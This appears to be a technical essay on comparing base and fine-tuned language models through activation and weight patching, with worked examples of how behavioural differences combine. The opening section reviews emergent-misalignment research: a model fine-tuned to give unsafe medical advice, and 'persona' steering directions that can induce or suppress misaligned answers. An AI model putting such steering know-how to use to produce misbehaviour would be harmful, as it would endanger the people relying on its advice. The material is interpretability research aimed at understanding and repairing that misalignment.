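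The experimenter opens with the claim that copying the 17 heads makes the bad model safe and that the reverse is not true. The natural reading is that copying the same heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model failed to make it unsafe. The experimenter never ran that copy. Only a different intervention went in both directions, a single direction in activation space, computed by averaging each model's internal state over medical prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The results on 15 questions were:

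| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Base, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Removing and adding the direction have equal-sized effects on safe answers but not on unsafe ones. Removal increases safe answers by five (from 1 to 6), and addition reduces them by five (from 14 to 9). Removal reduces unsafe answers by seven, but addition increases them by only two. Adding the random direction to the base model also reduced safe answers by two and produced one unsafe answer, so at most three of the five lost safe answers, and one of the two added unsafe answers, are specific to the real direction. There is no matching count of written answers for removing a random direction. With 15 questions, differences of this size could easily be chance.

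The third output is the base model's multiple-choice margin for the safe option. Adding the direction lowered it from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random direction lowered it only to 19.9. By this measure, the direction almost completely removed the preference for safe answers, yet most of the written answers were still safe.

The experimenter contrasts the weak result with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that misbehave on unrelated questions after narrow harmful training. Adding a "toxic persona" direction made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from fine-tuned versions suppressed their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found this direction by narrowing 2.1 million candidates to the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then keeping the ten that were best at steering the model. The medical experiment tested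 only the average difference between two models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 20% of the candidate directions made an aligned model misbehave when added to its activations. The fewest succeeded in Llama and Qwen models, and the size of a candidate's activation shift did not predict its effect. The strongest candidate, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. Adding a direction at a chosen strength can therefore push a model further than fine-tuning did, which makes it a poor substitute for copying the fine-tuned model's activations.

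### Is the safe behaviour only outvoted?

The experimenter's explanation is that the adapter is added to frozen weights, so the safe behaviour is still there and the adapter only outweighs it. Copying back a few heads restores the safe answer, but no equally small set of components would install the bad behaviour.

This could happen if components simply add votes for or against the safe answer. Suppose the margin for the safe answer is +10 in the base model and −2 in the fine-tuned one, and the 17 heads account for 5 of the 12 points between them. Copying the heads from the base model into the fine-tuned model raises its margin to +3, so it answers safely. Copying them from the fine-tuned model into the base model lowers its margin to +5, and it still answers safely because it started further from zero, where the answer changes. If the measured output is the answer, bad advice looks AND-like,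 with N = 1 and D = 0. If it is the margin, both scores are 5/12 and the difference between the models is additive.

The most direct test, which is missing, would copy the 17 heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model and record both the margin and the written answers, with random sets of heads for comparison. If the patched base model gave unsafe answers at close to the fine-tuned model's rate, that would refute the claimed asymmetry. If the answers stay safe but the margin moves as far as it does when patching in the other direction, the voting explanation fits. If the margin hardly moves, the heads' effect depends on other changes in the fine-tuned model.

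The experimenter names this test and says that it would count against the explanation if a fully fine-tuned model were equally easy to repair. The second test is harder to interpret because any fine-tuned weight matrix is the original matrix plus a change, whether or not the original was frozen. A different result might therefore reflect the size or complexity of the change.

The evidence for the explanation is fairly weak. The experimenter points out that the components the adapter changed most weren't the ones that affected the behaviour, but a head's activation can change because an earlier layer changed. A crosscoder, a tool for finding features in both models at once, found none that belonged only to the bad model, though it may have missed them. The two models chose the same top token 83% of the time on non-medical questions, but this could also happen with a new mechanism specific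 to medicine. The results come from one random seed and one training recipe, and the experimenter presents the numbers as worked examples rather than measurements.

### Later tests on similar models

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published the reverse copy of the 17 heads, but two studies come close. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They selected five heads per model and replaced their outputs with the base model's:

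| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unpatched | Five selected heads from base | Random heads from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random column shows the average over ten random sets matched by layer. The August experiment has no such control for written answers. Each rate comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The repair is weakest for medical advice, where most of the misaligned answers remain.

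Haseeb and Tahir had chosen the heads by copying in the other direction, from each fine-tuned model into the base model. They measured how far the base model's internal state moved towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, but did not have the patched base model generate answers. Copying all five heads closed about 22% of the gap for medical advice, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. These shares can't be compared with the falls in the table to calculate an interaction, because they measure a different output.

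Loos and Eberle did generate answers in both directions, and their denoising score of about 0.67 for bad medical advice shows that copied activations can produce much of the behaviour. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but their experiment isn't a replication, because their patch covers far more than 17 heads and their fine-tuned model was rarely misaligned.

When Loos and Eberle left the last prompt token and the generated answer out of the patch, they classed misalignment in Qwen as needing both the stored values and the fine-tuned weights. The fine-tuned model relied on its stored values, but these were not enough to misalign the base model. The August experimenter claimed this same asymmetry, but in this case it disappeared when the patch covered more of the text.

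Loos and Eberle also found that, for habits such as always answering in German, fully fine-tuned models relied less on their stored values than LoRA models did, so copying in the base model's values was less effective at removing the habit. This fits the August experimenter's guess that full fine-tunes are harder to repair, although higher learning rates had the same effect.

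## Chains of changed components, and patching weights instead of activations

The algebra with f(S) assumed that no changed component feeds into another. In a transformer they usually do, so a head's activation can change even if its weights did not. Copying the head's activation transfers the effects of earlier changes along with the effect of its own weight change, while copying its weights transfers only its own change.

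### A two-layer chain

Suppose that layer 1 outputs a number a and layer 2 multiplies it by a weight w:

output = w × a

In the base model a = 1 and w = 1, so the output is 1. Fine-tuning raises a to 3 and w to 2, so the output becomes 6 and the gap is 5.

| What the experimenter copies | Patched base model | D | Patched fine-tuned model | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1's activation | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.8 |
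| Layer 2's weight | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2's activation | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Copying layer 1's weights would give the same scores as copying its activation, because nothing before layer 1 has changed.)

Layer 1's activation and layer 2's weight both have an interaction of +0.4, so the chain behaves like a partial AND. Writing Δ for the change made by fine-tuning, and using base values for w and a, the gap splits into

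w × Δa + a × Δw + Δa × Δw = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5

The larger a contributes 2 points alone, the larger w contributes 1 alone, and the last 2 points are the interaction.

Layer 2's activation has D = N = 1, even though layer 2 accounts for only part of the change. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 2, the output would have risen from 1 to 2. The copied value of 6 also includes the larger a from layer 1. If w had not changed at all, layer 2's activation would still score 1 in both directions, but its weight would score 0 in both.

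In a real transformer, a late component rarely carries everything, because earlier signals can bypass it through the residual stream. We can add a bypass to the example by making the output a + w × a, which is 2 in the base model and 9 in the fine-tuned one. Layer 2's activation then has D = N = 5/7, or about 0.71. These equal scores make layer 2 look additive, even though layer 1's scores differ (D = 0.57 and N = 0.86). A component's two scores are equal whenever its output is one term in the final sum, so equal scores for a late activation are weak evidence about how the upstream changes combine.

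Weight patches also fit the earlier algebra better than activation patches do. With two changes, the noising score of one should be 1 minus the denoising score of the other. In the original chain this holds for the weights, where layer 1 has N = 0.8 and layer 2 has D = 0.2. It fails for the activations, where layer 2 has D = 1, because copying layer 2's activation overwrites layer 1's contribution and so the experimenter can't set the two independently. This problem doesn't arise with weights, so f(S) makes sense for them even when one component feeds another.

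A chain can also be OR-like or nearly additive. If layer 2 caps its output at 3, the larger a is enough to reach the cap on its own (D = 1, N = 0.5), so the difference is OR-like. Without a cap, small changes combine almost additively. If fine-tuning raises a and w by only 10% each, each has D of about 0.48 and N of about 0.52.

Weight patching can also miss heads that matter, because a head given its fine-tuned weights still receives the base model's input. If the head has learned to respond to a marker that only the fine-tuned model's earlier layers produce, that marker is absent in the base model and the head scores D = 0, even though it changed and the behaviour depends on it. A weight patch acts at every token position unless the experimenter swaps the weights token by token.

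### Better entity tracking after arithmetic training

The study that introduced cross-model activation patching deals with a chain of this kind. Prakash and colleagues gave models descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple", and guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it:

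| Model | Further training | Accuracy | Accuracy with only Llama's 72 circuit heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

For the last column, they found the heads that Llama uses for this task and replaced every other head's output with its average. The 72 heads form four groups that work in sequence:

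1. Five Structure Readers, at the earlier mention of the box's label, gather information about that part of the text.
2. Twenty Position Detectors, at the label in the question, work out where in the list the right object stands.
3. Seven Position Transmitters bring this position to the last token.
4. Forty Value Fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and retrieve its name.

Goat and FLoat each have a circuit of 175 heads, with the same four roles as the 72 heads in Llama's circuit. Each contains 54 of those 72 heads in the same role.

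Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of one group at a time from each fine-tuned model into Llama to find out why Goat and FLoat do better. The Value Fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy from 0.66 to the fine-tuned level of 0.82, so D is about 1. The Position Transmitters gave a smaller but still substantial gain. The study reports no gain over Llama's normal accuracy from the other two groups.

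The Value Fetchers come last in the sequence, and their activations include any improvement in the position information they receive, so the chain example predicts a score near 1 for them wherever fine-tuning made its changes. The gain from the Position Transmitters suggests that some of the improvement arises earlier and that Llama's own Value Fetchers can use it. Prakash and colleagues attribute the better performance both to the additional heads and to better encoding in the shared ones, but they call this speculation, and patching activations can't separate the two. In a one-model test, Llama's transmitter heads carried position about equally well in Goat and in Llama. That test covered 5 heads, while the cross-model patch covered 15 of Goat's transmitters, so the additional heads may account for much of the gain.

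Prakash and colleagues patched only into the base model, so we don't know whether Goat's accuracy would fall back to 0.66 if its Value Fetchers were given Llama's activations. Other heads might keep it higher. In another test, they removed all the Value Fetchers from each model's own circuit. Llama's accuracy fell to 0.19, but Goat kept an accuracy of 0.41 and FLoat 0.51, well above chance. This suggests that the fine-tuned models have more than one way to retrieve the object, which would make N smaller than D. However, the result isn't a noising score, because the test removes the heads' whole contribution and not just the part that fine-tuning changed.

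Another result makes D harder to interpret. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of all of Llama's heads outside Goat's circuit with their averages, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. That closes about 0.69 of the gap to Goat without copying anything from Goat. They guess that some of the replaced heads push the output away from the right answer. If so, Llama already had much of the ability, and the copied Value Fetchers may partly be counteracting those heads instead of supplying information that Llama lacked.

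Copying only the weights of the Value Fetchers into Llama would help show where the improvement in their activations comes from. If Llama's accuracy stayed near 0.66, most of that improvement would have to come from earlier layers or depend on them.

### Scoring weights and activations on the same scale

In April 2026, Sun and colleagues published Weight Patching, a method for making this kind of comparison. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Their six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, adding a title or writing entirely in capital letters.

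The choice of the next token doesn't show whether a model will follow such an instruction through a long answer, so Sun and colleagues measure an internal state instead. They run the tuned model with and without the instruction and average the difference in its residual stream at a middle-to-late layer. This gives a direction v for each task. F(model, x) is the similarity between v and a model's state at that layer on prompt x. The gap is

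G(x) = F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)

and the weight score and the activation score of a component c are

E_w(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / G(x)

E_a(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's tuned activation, x) − F(base, x)] / G(x)

Both are versions of D, with the state F as the behaviour. Components after the chosen layer can't affect F, so for those components Sun and colleagues measure how close the patched model's next-token probabilities are to the tuned model's. They used only six tasks because the directions from the other IFEval instructions were too weak to use, and the results may not apply to those instructions.

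Two technical choices affect how far one can trust the weight scores. The first is that Sun and colleagues copy only each head's query and output weights, because the two smaller models share key and value weights among several heads. The weight score therefore leaves out any change that fine-tuning made to the key and value weights, and may understate the role of heads.

The second concerns the neuron rankings. Patching neurons one by one took about 25 hours in the 3-billion model and 20 days in the 13-billion one, so the rankings use an estimate that takes seconds. It multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of F in the base model (how fast F responds to a tiny change in that weight), adds up the products, and divides by G. The top 1,000 neurons by this estimate overlapped with those from exact patching by 80% in the smallest model, but by only 53% and 49% in the larger two.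 The estimate is exact for the chain above, but it would miss a neuron whose effect in the base model lies below a threshold, because the gradient there is zero. Denoising already tends to miss these AND-like cases.

### Damaging to remove but weak when inserted

The two scores pick out different components. For the capital-letters task, the activation score favours attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while the weight score favours neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues describe the overlap between the top-ranked components as limited. They then removed or inserted whole groups of top-ranked components and checked whether the model followed the instruction:

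| Components | Removed from the tuned model | Inserted into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier heads with high activation scores | Sharp loss | Limited recovery |
| Earlier neurons with high weight scores | Larger loss | Much larger recovery |
| Later heads | Some cause a loss | Weak recovery |
| Later neurons | Rapid loss | Large recovery |

"Earlier" and "later" here mean before and after the layer where they measure F.

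The heads with high activation scores resemble layer 2 of the chain, whose activation has D = 1 but whose weight has only D = 0.2 and N = 0.6. Sun and colleagues define inserting a group as copying its weights, so these heads receive their tuned weights but still take input from the base model's early neurons. The limited recovery suggests that much of the difference in their activations came from upstream. The missing key and value weights may also have limited recovery.

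Whether the heads interact positively, in the sense of N − D, depends on what "ablation" means in this study. Noising would put the base model's weights back into the tuned model. Sun and colleagues say that ablation uses the same replacement rule as insertion, which points to base weights, but the rule they write out only copies tuned weights into the base model. Elsewhere they call the removals "knockout", which often means setting a component to zero. In the chain, returning w to its base value removes 3 of the 5 points, so N = 0.6, whereas setting w to zero removes all 6 points of output, a loss of 1.2 on the same scale. If fine-tuning had left w at 1 and changed only a, N would be 0, but zeroing w would still remove the whole output. Until someone repeats the removals explicitly with base weights, the table only suggests an AND-like difference.

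Sun and colleagues also tried to show that the early neurons feed the middle-layer heads. For each of the 20 heads with the highest activation scores, they found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported the input the head required. On average, about 35% of these neurons also had high weight scores. For the best-matching head on each task, the overlap was about 55%. Some of the overlap arises because both lists come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same F. Still, the overlap is consistent with a chain from early neurons to later heads.

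The early neurons don't contribute independently. Removing a fairly small set of them could make the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it, whereas later neurons behaved more additively. This resembles the earlier case in which the behaviour needs any two of three heads, but with many more components. Part of the abruptness may come from the all-or-nothing test, because a single lower-case word makes an answer fail. But the behaviour declined more gradually on the same test when later neurons were removed, so the test is probably not the whole explanation.

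Finally, Sun and colleagues copied the weights of the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models. In all three models, components chosen by weight score restored more instruction following than those chosen by activation score. This result is useful for transferring a behaviour by editing weights. But the comparison favours the weight score as a test of which ranking better describes the mechanism, because it uses the same operation that defines that score.

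Within each neuron, the weights that determine when it fires mattered more than those that determine what it adds to the residual stream. Hong and colleagues found something similar in their unlearning experiments, where restoring the weights that determine what a neuron adds recovered almost nothing.

### Swapping blocks of layers in both orders

An October 2026 study of speech recognition swaps much larger parts, and does so in both orders. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned the text-generating part of three speech models on recordings of five Chinese dialects. At some learning rates, recognition became far worse within the first few updates and then recovered. To locate the damage, they built two hybrids for every possible boundary n between layers:

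- The forward hybrid has the pretrained model's layers up to n and the fine-tuned model's layers after it.
- The reverse hybrid has the fine-tuned model's layers up to n and the pretrained model's layers after it.

They did this for the checkpoint after each of the first ten updates and measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the correct text's length.

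In the reverse hybrid, copying weights has the same effect as patching the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream at every position.

Each hybrid also does double duty. The forward hybrid is the base model with a changed upper block, which gives that block's D, and equally the fine-tuned model with its lower block restored, which gives the lower block's N. The two hybrids at one boundary therefore provide all four scores. If the lower and upper blocks contribute additively, the two curves mirror each other, meaning that at every boundary

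forward error + reverse error = pretrained error + fine-tuned error

Here is how this would look at one boundary, with invented error rates of 20% for the pretrained model and 60% for the damaged one:

| Forward hybrid | Reverse hybrid | Sum | Pattern of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 80% | Additive |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | AND-like: errors need both changed blocks |
| 60% | 60% | 120% | OR-like: either changed block is enough |

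Wang and colleagues plot both curves but don't report their sum or say whether they mirror each other. Their description suggests that they often don't. They find strong incompatibility between the pretrained layers and those of the damaged checkpoints, at depths that vary between models and from one update to the next. By the tenth update, when recognition is recovering, the curves are generally smoother and the mismatch is smaller. At the highest learning rate, where the models never fully recovered, no region of layers could consistently restore recognition. That would fit an OR-like pattern, in which the damage left in the rest of the network is enough to cause errors.

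However, a sum above 80% in this example wouldn't prove that each block is damaged by itself. Both hybrids join layers from different checkpoints, and the mismatch alone could cause errors. The curves also come from the first ten of 391 updates, so they describe the temporary collapse, not how the finished models learned the dialects.

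## Two paths to a newly learned fact: an experiment in both directions

An experimenter can also swap weights by token position instead of by layer. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* to find where a fine-tuned model retrieves a newly learned fact. They call the method dynamic weight grafting. A revised version of the paper appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference as *Dynamic Weight Grafting*.

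In the Halvern example, the fine-tuned model could retrieve the mayor's name at either of two points in the prompt. It could add information about Ines to the residual stream while processing the word "Halvern", and then only need to read that information at the last token. Nief and colleagues call this enrichment. Or it could process "Halvern" much as the base model does and look up the mayor only at the last token, just before producing the name, which they call recall. A model could also learn both paths, which could then combine in an OR-like or AND-like way.

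### Invented films and four models

To control what the models learned, Nief and colleagues generated 1,000 records of made-up films. One record casts the real actors Robson Green and Paige Turco in "Philosophy of the Perfect Writing", a 2018 drama set in South Paigeland. The researchers turned the records into just under 10,000 training texts using five article-like templates and five shorter ones, some in question-and-answer form. The main test prompt names the first actor, and the model has to supply the second. For example, "Robson Green starred in a movie with" should continue with "Paige".

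They fine-tuned four fairly small models:

| Model | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 32 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2.2 billion | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 16 |

The Gemma model had already had instruction training, so "base model" here means Gemma as it was before it learned about the films.

An answer counts as correct if the right name is among the model's five most likely next tokens. The base models score close to zero, and the fine-tuned Gemma scores 100%. Gemma's accuracy after a graft is therefore roughly the share of the gap between its base and fine-tuned versions that the graft closes.

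### Eight combinations of weights

The procedure processes the prompt one token at a time and can change weights between tokens. To graft the fine-tuned weights at the actor's name and the last token only, it works like this:

1. Process "Robson Green" with the fine-tuned weights, and store the resulting attention keys and values.
2. Switch to the base weights for "starred in a movie". These tokens can attend to what the first step stored.
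3. Switch back to the fine-tuned weights for "with", and read off the prediction.

Nief and colleagues graft weights because a copied activation would also overwrite what earlier layers had computed.

The prompt now has three blocks: the actor's name, the last token and the remaining tokens. Each block can run on base or fine-tuned weights, which makes eight combinations, including the two original models. Because the study covers all eight, it would detect a nested difference between the three blocks, such as (A OR B) AND C, but it could still miss one inside a block.

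Grafting one block into the base model is denoising, and grafting everything except that block amounts to noising it. (The match isn't perfect, because every mixed model uses the base model's final matrix, which converts the residual stream into logits. The revised study also tried the fine-tuned matrix and found the same pattern, but with higher accuracy when only the name was grafted.)

Nief and colleagues in effect use these scores as their criteria, calling a part sufficient if its D is high and necessary if its N is high.

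The text of the study gives exact accuracies for only two of these grafts, so the table describes the others in words:

| Tokens with fine-tuned weights | Direction | Gemma | Llama | Pythia | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Denoising | Lower than name and last | Lower than name and last | Lower than name and last | 28% |
| Last only | Denoising | 53% | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
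| Name and last | Denoising | Full or nearly full | Full or nearly full | Full or nearly full | Full or nearly full |
| All except name | Noising | No better than last only | Better than last only | Much better than last only | Much better than last only |
| All except last | Noising | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Much higher than the others |
| All except name and last | Noising | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

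In the main prompt, the last token is also the preposition that goes with "starred", so the model might retrieve the fact at that token because it is a preposition, not because it is last. A second prompt asks "Who starred in a movie alongside Robson Green?" and begins the answer with "An actor named", so the last token is no longer the preposition. The results were similar, which rules out this explanation fairly well.

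### In Gemma, the earlier tokens help but can't replace the last one

Gemma has the numbers needed for both scores if we treat all the tokens before the last one as a single block:

| Block | D | N | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.53 | About 1 | About +0.47 |
| All earlier tokens | About 0 | 0.47 | About +0.47 |

The fine-tuned weights at the last token retrieve about half of the facts even when the base model has processed the actor's name. The reverse arrangement, with the fine-tuned model processing the name and the base weights at the last token, retrieves almost none. Gemma therefore has one path that often works alone, and earlier processing makes that path more reliable.

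Because top-5 accuracy counts facts, these scores also tell us something about individual facts. Let a be the share that the last token retrieves alone, b the share that the earlier tokens retrieve alone, and c the share that appears in both groups, for which either block is enough. The share that needs both blocks is then 1 − a − b + c. The interaction is 1 − a − b, so

interaction = share that needs both − share for which either is enough

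This assumes that the fine-tuned model gets every fact right and the base model gets none, which is approximately true of Gemma. Since b is close to zero, c must be too. So about 53% of the facts need only the last token's new weights, about 47% need both blocks, and practically none have two interchangeable paths. In a model with a less extreme b, an average interaction of zero could result from equal numbers of AND-like and OR-like facts, which an experimenter would notice only by recording which grafts succeed on each fact.

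In Llama and Pythia, the result is also near zero when only the last token keeps its base weights, so they too have practically no facts that either block can retrieve alone.

### In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the words in between can replace the name

In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, leaving only the actor's name at its base weights gives much higher accuracy than grafting the last token alone. The two accuracies would be the same if only the name and the last token mattered, so the remaining tokens, "starred in a movie", must contribute something when they have their fine-tuned weights.

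Nief and colleagues suggest that tokens between the name and the end can also retrieve the co-star, and that the last token then picks up the result. They leave this path unexplored, but the eight combinations already show roughly how it fits in:

- The remaining tokens do almost nothing alone, so their D is about 0.
- The model does almost as well without their new weights, because the name and the last token are enough. Their N is also about 0.
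- Once the name is back at its base weights, the remaining tokens make a large difference.

The nested difference (A OR B) AND C predicts this, where A is the name, B is the remaining tokens and C is the last token. Pythia fits it best, since using the new weights only at the last token has little effect, but the model fails without them there. The fit is only partial, because leaving out the new weights at the name may still reduce accuracy somewhat.

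Most of the redundancy in these models is between the name and the words after it, not between enrichment and recall. The model can prepare information for the last token in either place. An experimenter who patched each block once in each direction and kept only D and N would have concluded that the words after the name don't matter.

Grafting only the name works much better in GPT-2 XL than in the other three models, giving 28% accuracy, and so does grafting everything except the last token. The base model's last-token weights can therefore use much of what the fine-tuned weights added earlier. If the remaining tokens don't interfere, the model still gets at least 28% of the facts right when the last token uses the base weights, so the last token's N is at most 0.72.

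Even in GPT-2 XL, enrichment and recall can't be interchangeable for many facts, because either path could be enough only for facts that the last token retrieves alone, and it retrieves few. Nief and colleagues note that the four models differ in their attention mechanisms, position encodings and training data, among other things. They guess that newer models have more expressive attention, which would explain the stronger recall in Gemma and Llama, but comparing models that differ in so many ways can't show whether attention is the cause.

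### "Necessary and sufficient"

In a later summary, the researchers call the enrichment and recall pathways "necessary and sufficient" for retrieving the facts. That is fair for the two positions taken together. Grafting both closes nearly the whole gap, and grafting everything else closes almost none of it, so the pair has D and N close to 1 in all four models.

It doesn't follow that each path is necessary or that each is sufficient. Nief and colleagues write of the individual paths that "either alone can be sufficient, but at least one of them is necessary". That sounds like an OR gate, but the condition that omits only the last token counts against it. Three of the four models fail almost completely in that condition, even though the fine-tuned weights still process the actor's name and every other token before the last.

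The new weights at the last token are necessary in Gemma, Llama and Pythia, and sufficient for about half of the facts in Gemma. The new weights at the name help in every model, but other tokens can partly replace them in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is the only model with good evidence that enrichment survives without new weights at the last token.

The near-zero results also don't prove that the enriched name lacks the fact. Training on the film texts taught the models both who starred with whom and that this kind of sentence should continue with an actor's name. Putting base weights back at the last token removes both. In one example from Gemma with only the name grafted, the most likely next tokens were "a" (36.5%), "an" (15.1%) and "the" (9.1%), followed by the correct "Robert" at 1.6%. The model had some information about the co-star but mostly predicted a phrase like "a young actor".

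One could separate these explanations by running the last token on weights from a model trained on the same kind of text about different films. Those weights would handle the format but not contain the facts. If accuracy returned, the earlier tokens must have supplied the co-star. If it stayed near zero, the last token would need weights trained on the fact itself.

### Which weights recall the fact

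Nief and colleagues also trained models of this kind, but used them to study recall in more detail. They started from the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained only on sentences of the form "A starred with B" usually fails to learn that B starred with A. They trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders. Both models learned the task, but only the second could answer in the reversed order. Grafting parts of the second model into the first at the last token therefore shows which parts supply the fact.

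In Gemma and Llama, grafting only the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers worked almost as well as grafting all the attention and MLP weights. The output matrices turn the combined results of a layer's heads into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. Grafting the MLPs without these matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

Grafting either the MLP weights that read from the residual stream or those that write to it, along with the output matrices, recovered some of the facts, but good accuracy required both sets of MLP weights. The difference within a single layer is therefore partly AND-like. But for the instruction-following neurons that Sun and colleagues studied, the reading weights mattered more.

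These component experiments insert weights but don't test removing the same weights from the fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether that model depends on them. In Gemma, inserting the output matrices and MLPs gave higher accuracy than inserting the whole layer, so adding more of the donor's weights can reduce accuracy.

Another experiment combined weights from three models: the base model, a task model trained on other films and actors, and a relation model trained on the tested facts. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the hybrid used the task model's attention weights and the relation model's output matrices and MLPs. Nief and colleagues then grafted different parts of the task model at the actor's name. Accuracy reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama when they grafted the task model's attention weights there. When they grafted its MLPs instead, accuracy was about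 the same as with no graft at the name.

The task model had never seen these facts, so its weights can't have added the co-star to the actor's name. They must have helped in a more general way, perhaps by marking the name as the one to look up. "Enrichment" could therefore include this kind of preparation as well as adding facts, and some of the benefit of grafting the name could come from it. If so, the 47% of Gemma's facts that need both blocks don't all need factual information from the earlier tokens.

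### Scoring, training and real articles

The mixed models tend to predict common tokens such as "the", and the researchers sometimes saw film titles or punctuation where they expected a name. Names can also begin with several different tokens ("R", "Rob" or "Robert"). The researchers chose top-5 accuracy so that such cases wouldn't count as failures. They suspect that combining features from two models makes the network uncertain, so it reverts to tokens that are frequent in any text, but they didn't test this.

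Top-5 accuracy is a generous measure, however. The appendix lists the predictions for five randomly chosen facts in Gemma with only the last token grafted. Four of the five count as correct, but the right name comes first in only one. In another of these four, the model gives "John" a probability of 90.1% and the right answer, "Uta", 0.8%.

The revised study repeats the tests with other cut-offs and finds the same overall pattern, although single paths are weaker when the cut-off is stricter. A stricter cut-off therefore makes the difference look more AND-like if the fine-tuned model's accuracy stays high, even though the weights are unchanged.

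The main experiments trained the models so heavily that they forgot some earlier knowledge. When Nief and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews, each path on its own became weaker. So part of the recall path's 53% in Gemma may come from heavy training on repetitive sentences.

The prompt also affects which paths are available. In the revised study, one prompt includes the film's title as well as the first actor's name. Grafting the title's tokens alone was not enough to retrieve the co-star, but grafting them with the last token helped in all four models. Adding the title to a graft of the actor's name improved retrieval in GPT-2 XL, made almost no difference in Llama and Pythia, and worsened retrieval in Gemma.

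In the test closest to ordinary use, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five machine-written paraphrases of each. Grafting the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, and grafting everything else did no better than the base model. Each path alone was weaker than on the invented films, weak enough that the researchers also reported how often the right name was among the top 50 tokens. The real articles therefore offer less support for two independently sufficient paths than the synthetic ones do. Their results are also harder to interpret, because the articles mention people in varying orders and contexts, and Gemma's training data may have included information about some of the films from before their release.

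## Backup components that act only when another is removed

In the OR-like cases so far, both paths are active on every prompt, so denoising can reveal each of them. A network can also contain a path that contributes almost nothing until another one fails. If fine-tuning creates such a backup, patching one activation at a time can miss it with both noising and denoising. The only sign of the backup is then that the main component seems replaceable, but patching doesn't identify a replacement.

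### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation distinguish these two kinds of redundancy, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their terms to neural networks.

An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes at once, each enough by itself. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken.

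In preemption, one cause produces an effect and so prevents a second cause from producing it. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown hers. Mueller gives backup heads as an example of preemption in language models.

According to Mueller, removing components one at a time in a case of preemption finds the main component but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, and Billy never misses, removing Suzy's throw makes no measurable difference because the bottle still breaks.

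Mueller also expects preemption to be easier to find than overdetermination, because one can remove the known component and look for whatever takes its place. When two causes are always active, it is unclear where to start. With two models, overdetermination is probably easier to find, because the first denoising sweep reveals always-active paths.

### A quiet backup in the fine-tuned model

Suppose that fine-tuning on the Halvern documents changed two attention heads. Head A, in layer 14, brings "Ines" to the last position. Head B, in layer 20, can do this too, but only when the name isn't already there. The following result is a derivation, not an experiment, and it rests on four assumptions:

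- While A is active in the fine-tuned model, B's output is the same as in the base model.
- If A's contribution disappears from the fine-tuned model, B produces 0.8 of the behaviour.
- With its base weights, B never brings the name.
- No other change matters for this prompt.

| Run | From A | From B | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
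| Base model with A's fine-tuned activation | 1 | 0 | 1 | D = 1 for A |
| Fine-tuned model with A's base activation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | N = 0.2 for A |
| Base model with B's fine-tuned activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | D = 0 for B |
| Fine-tuned model with B's base activation | 1 | 0 | 1 | N = 0 for B |

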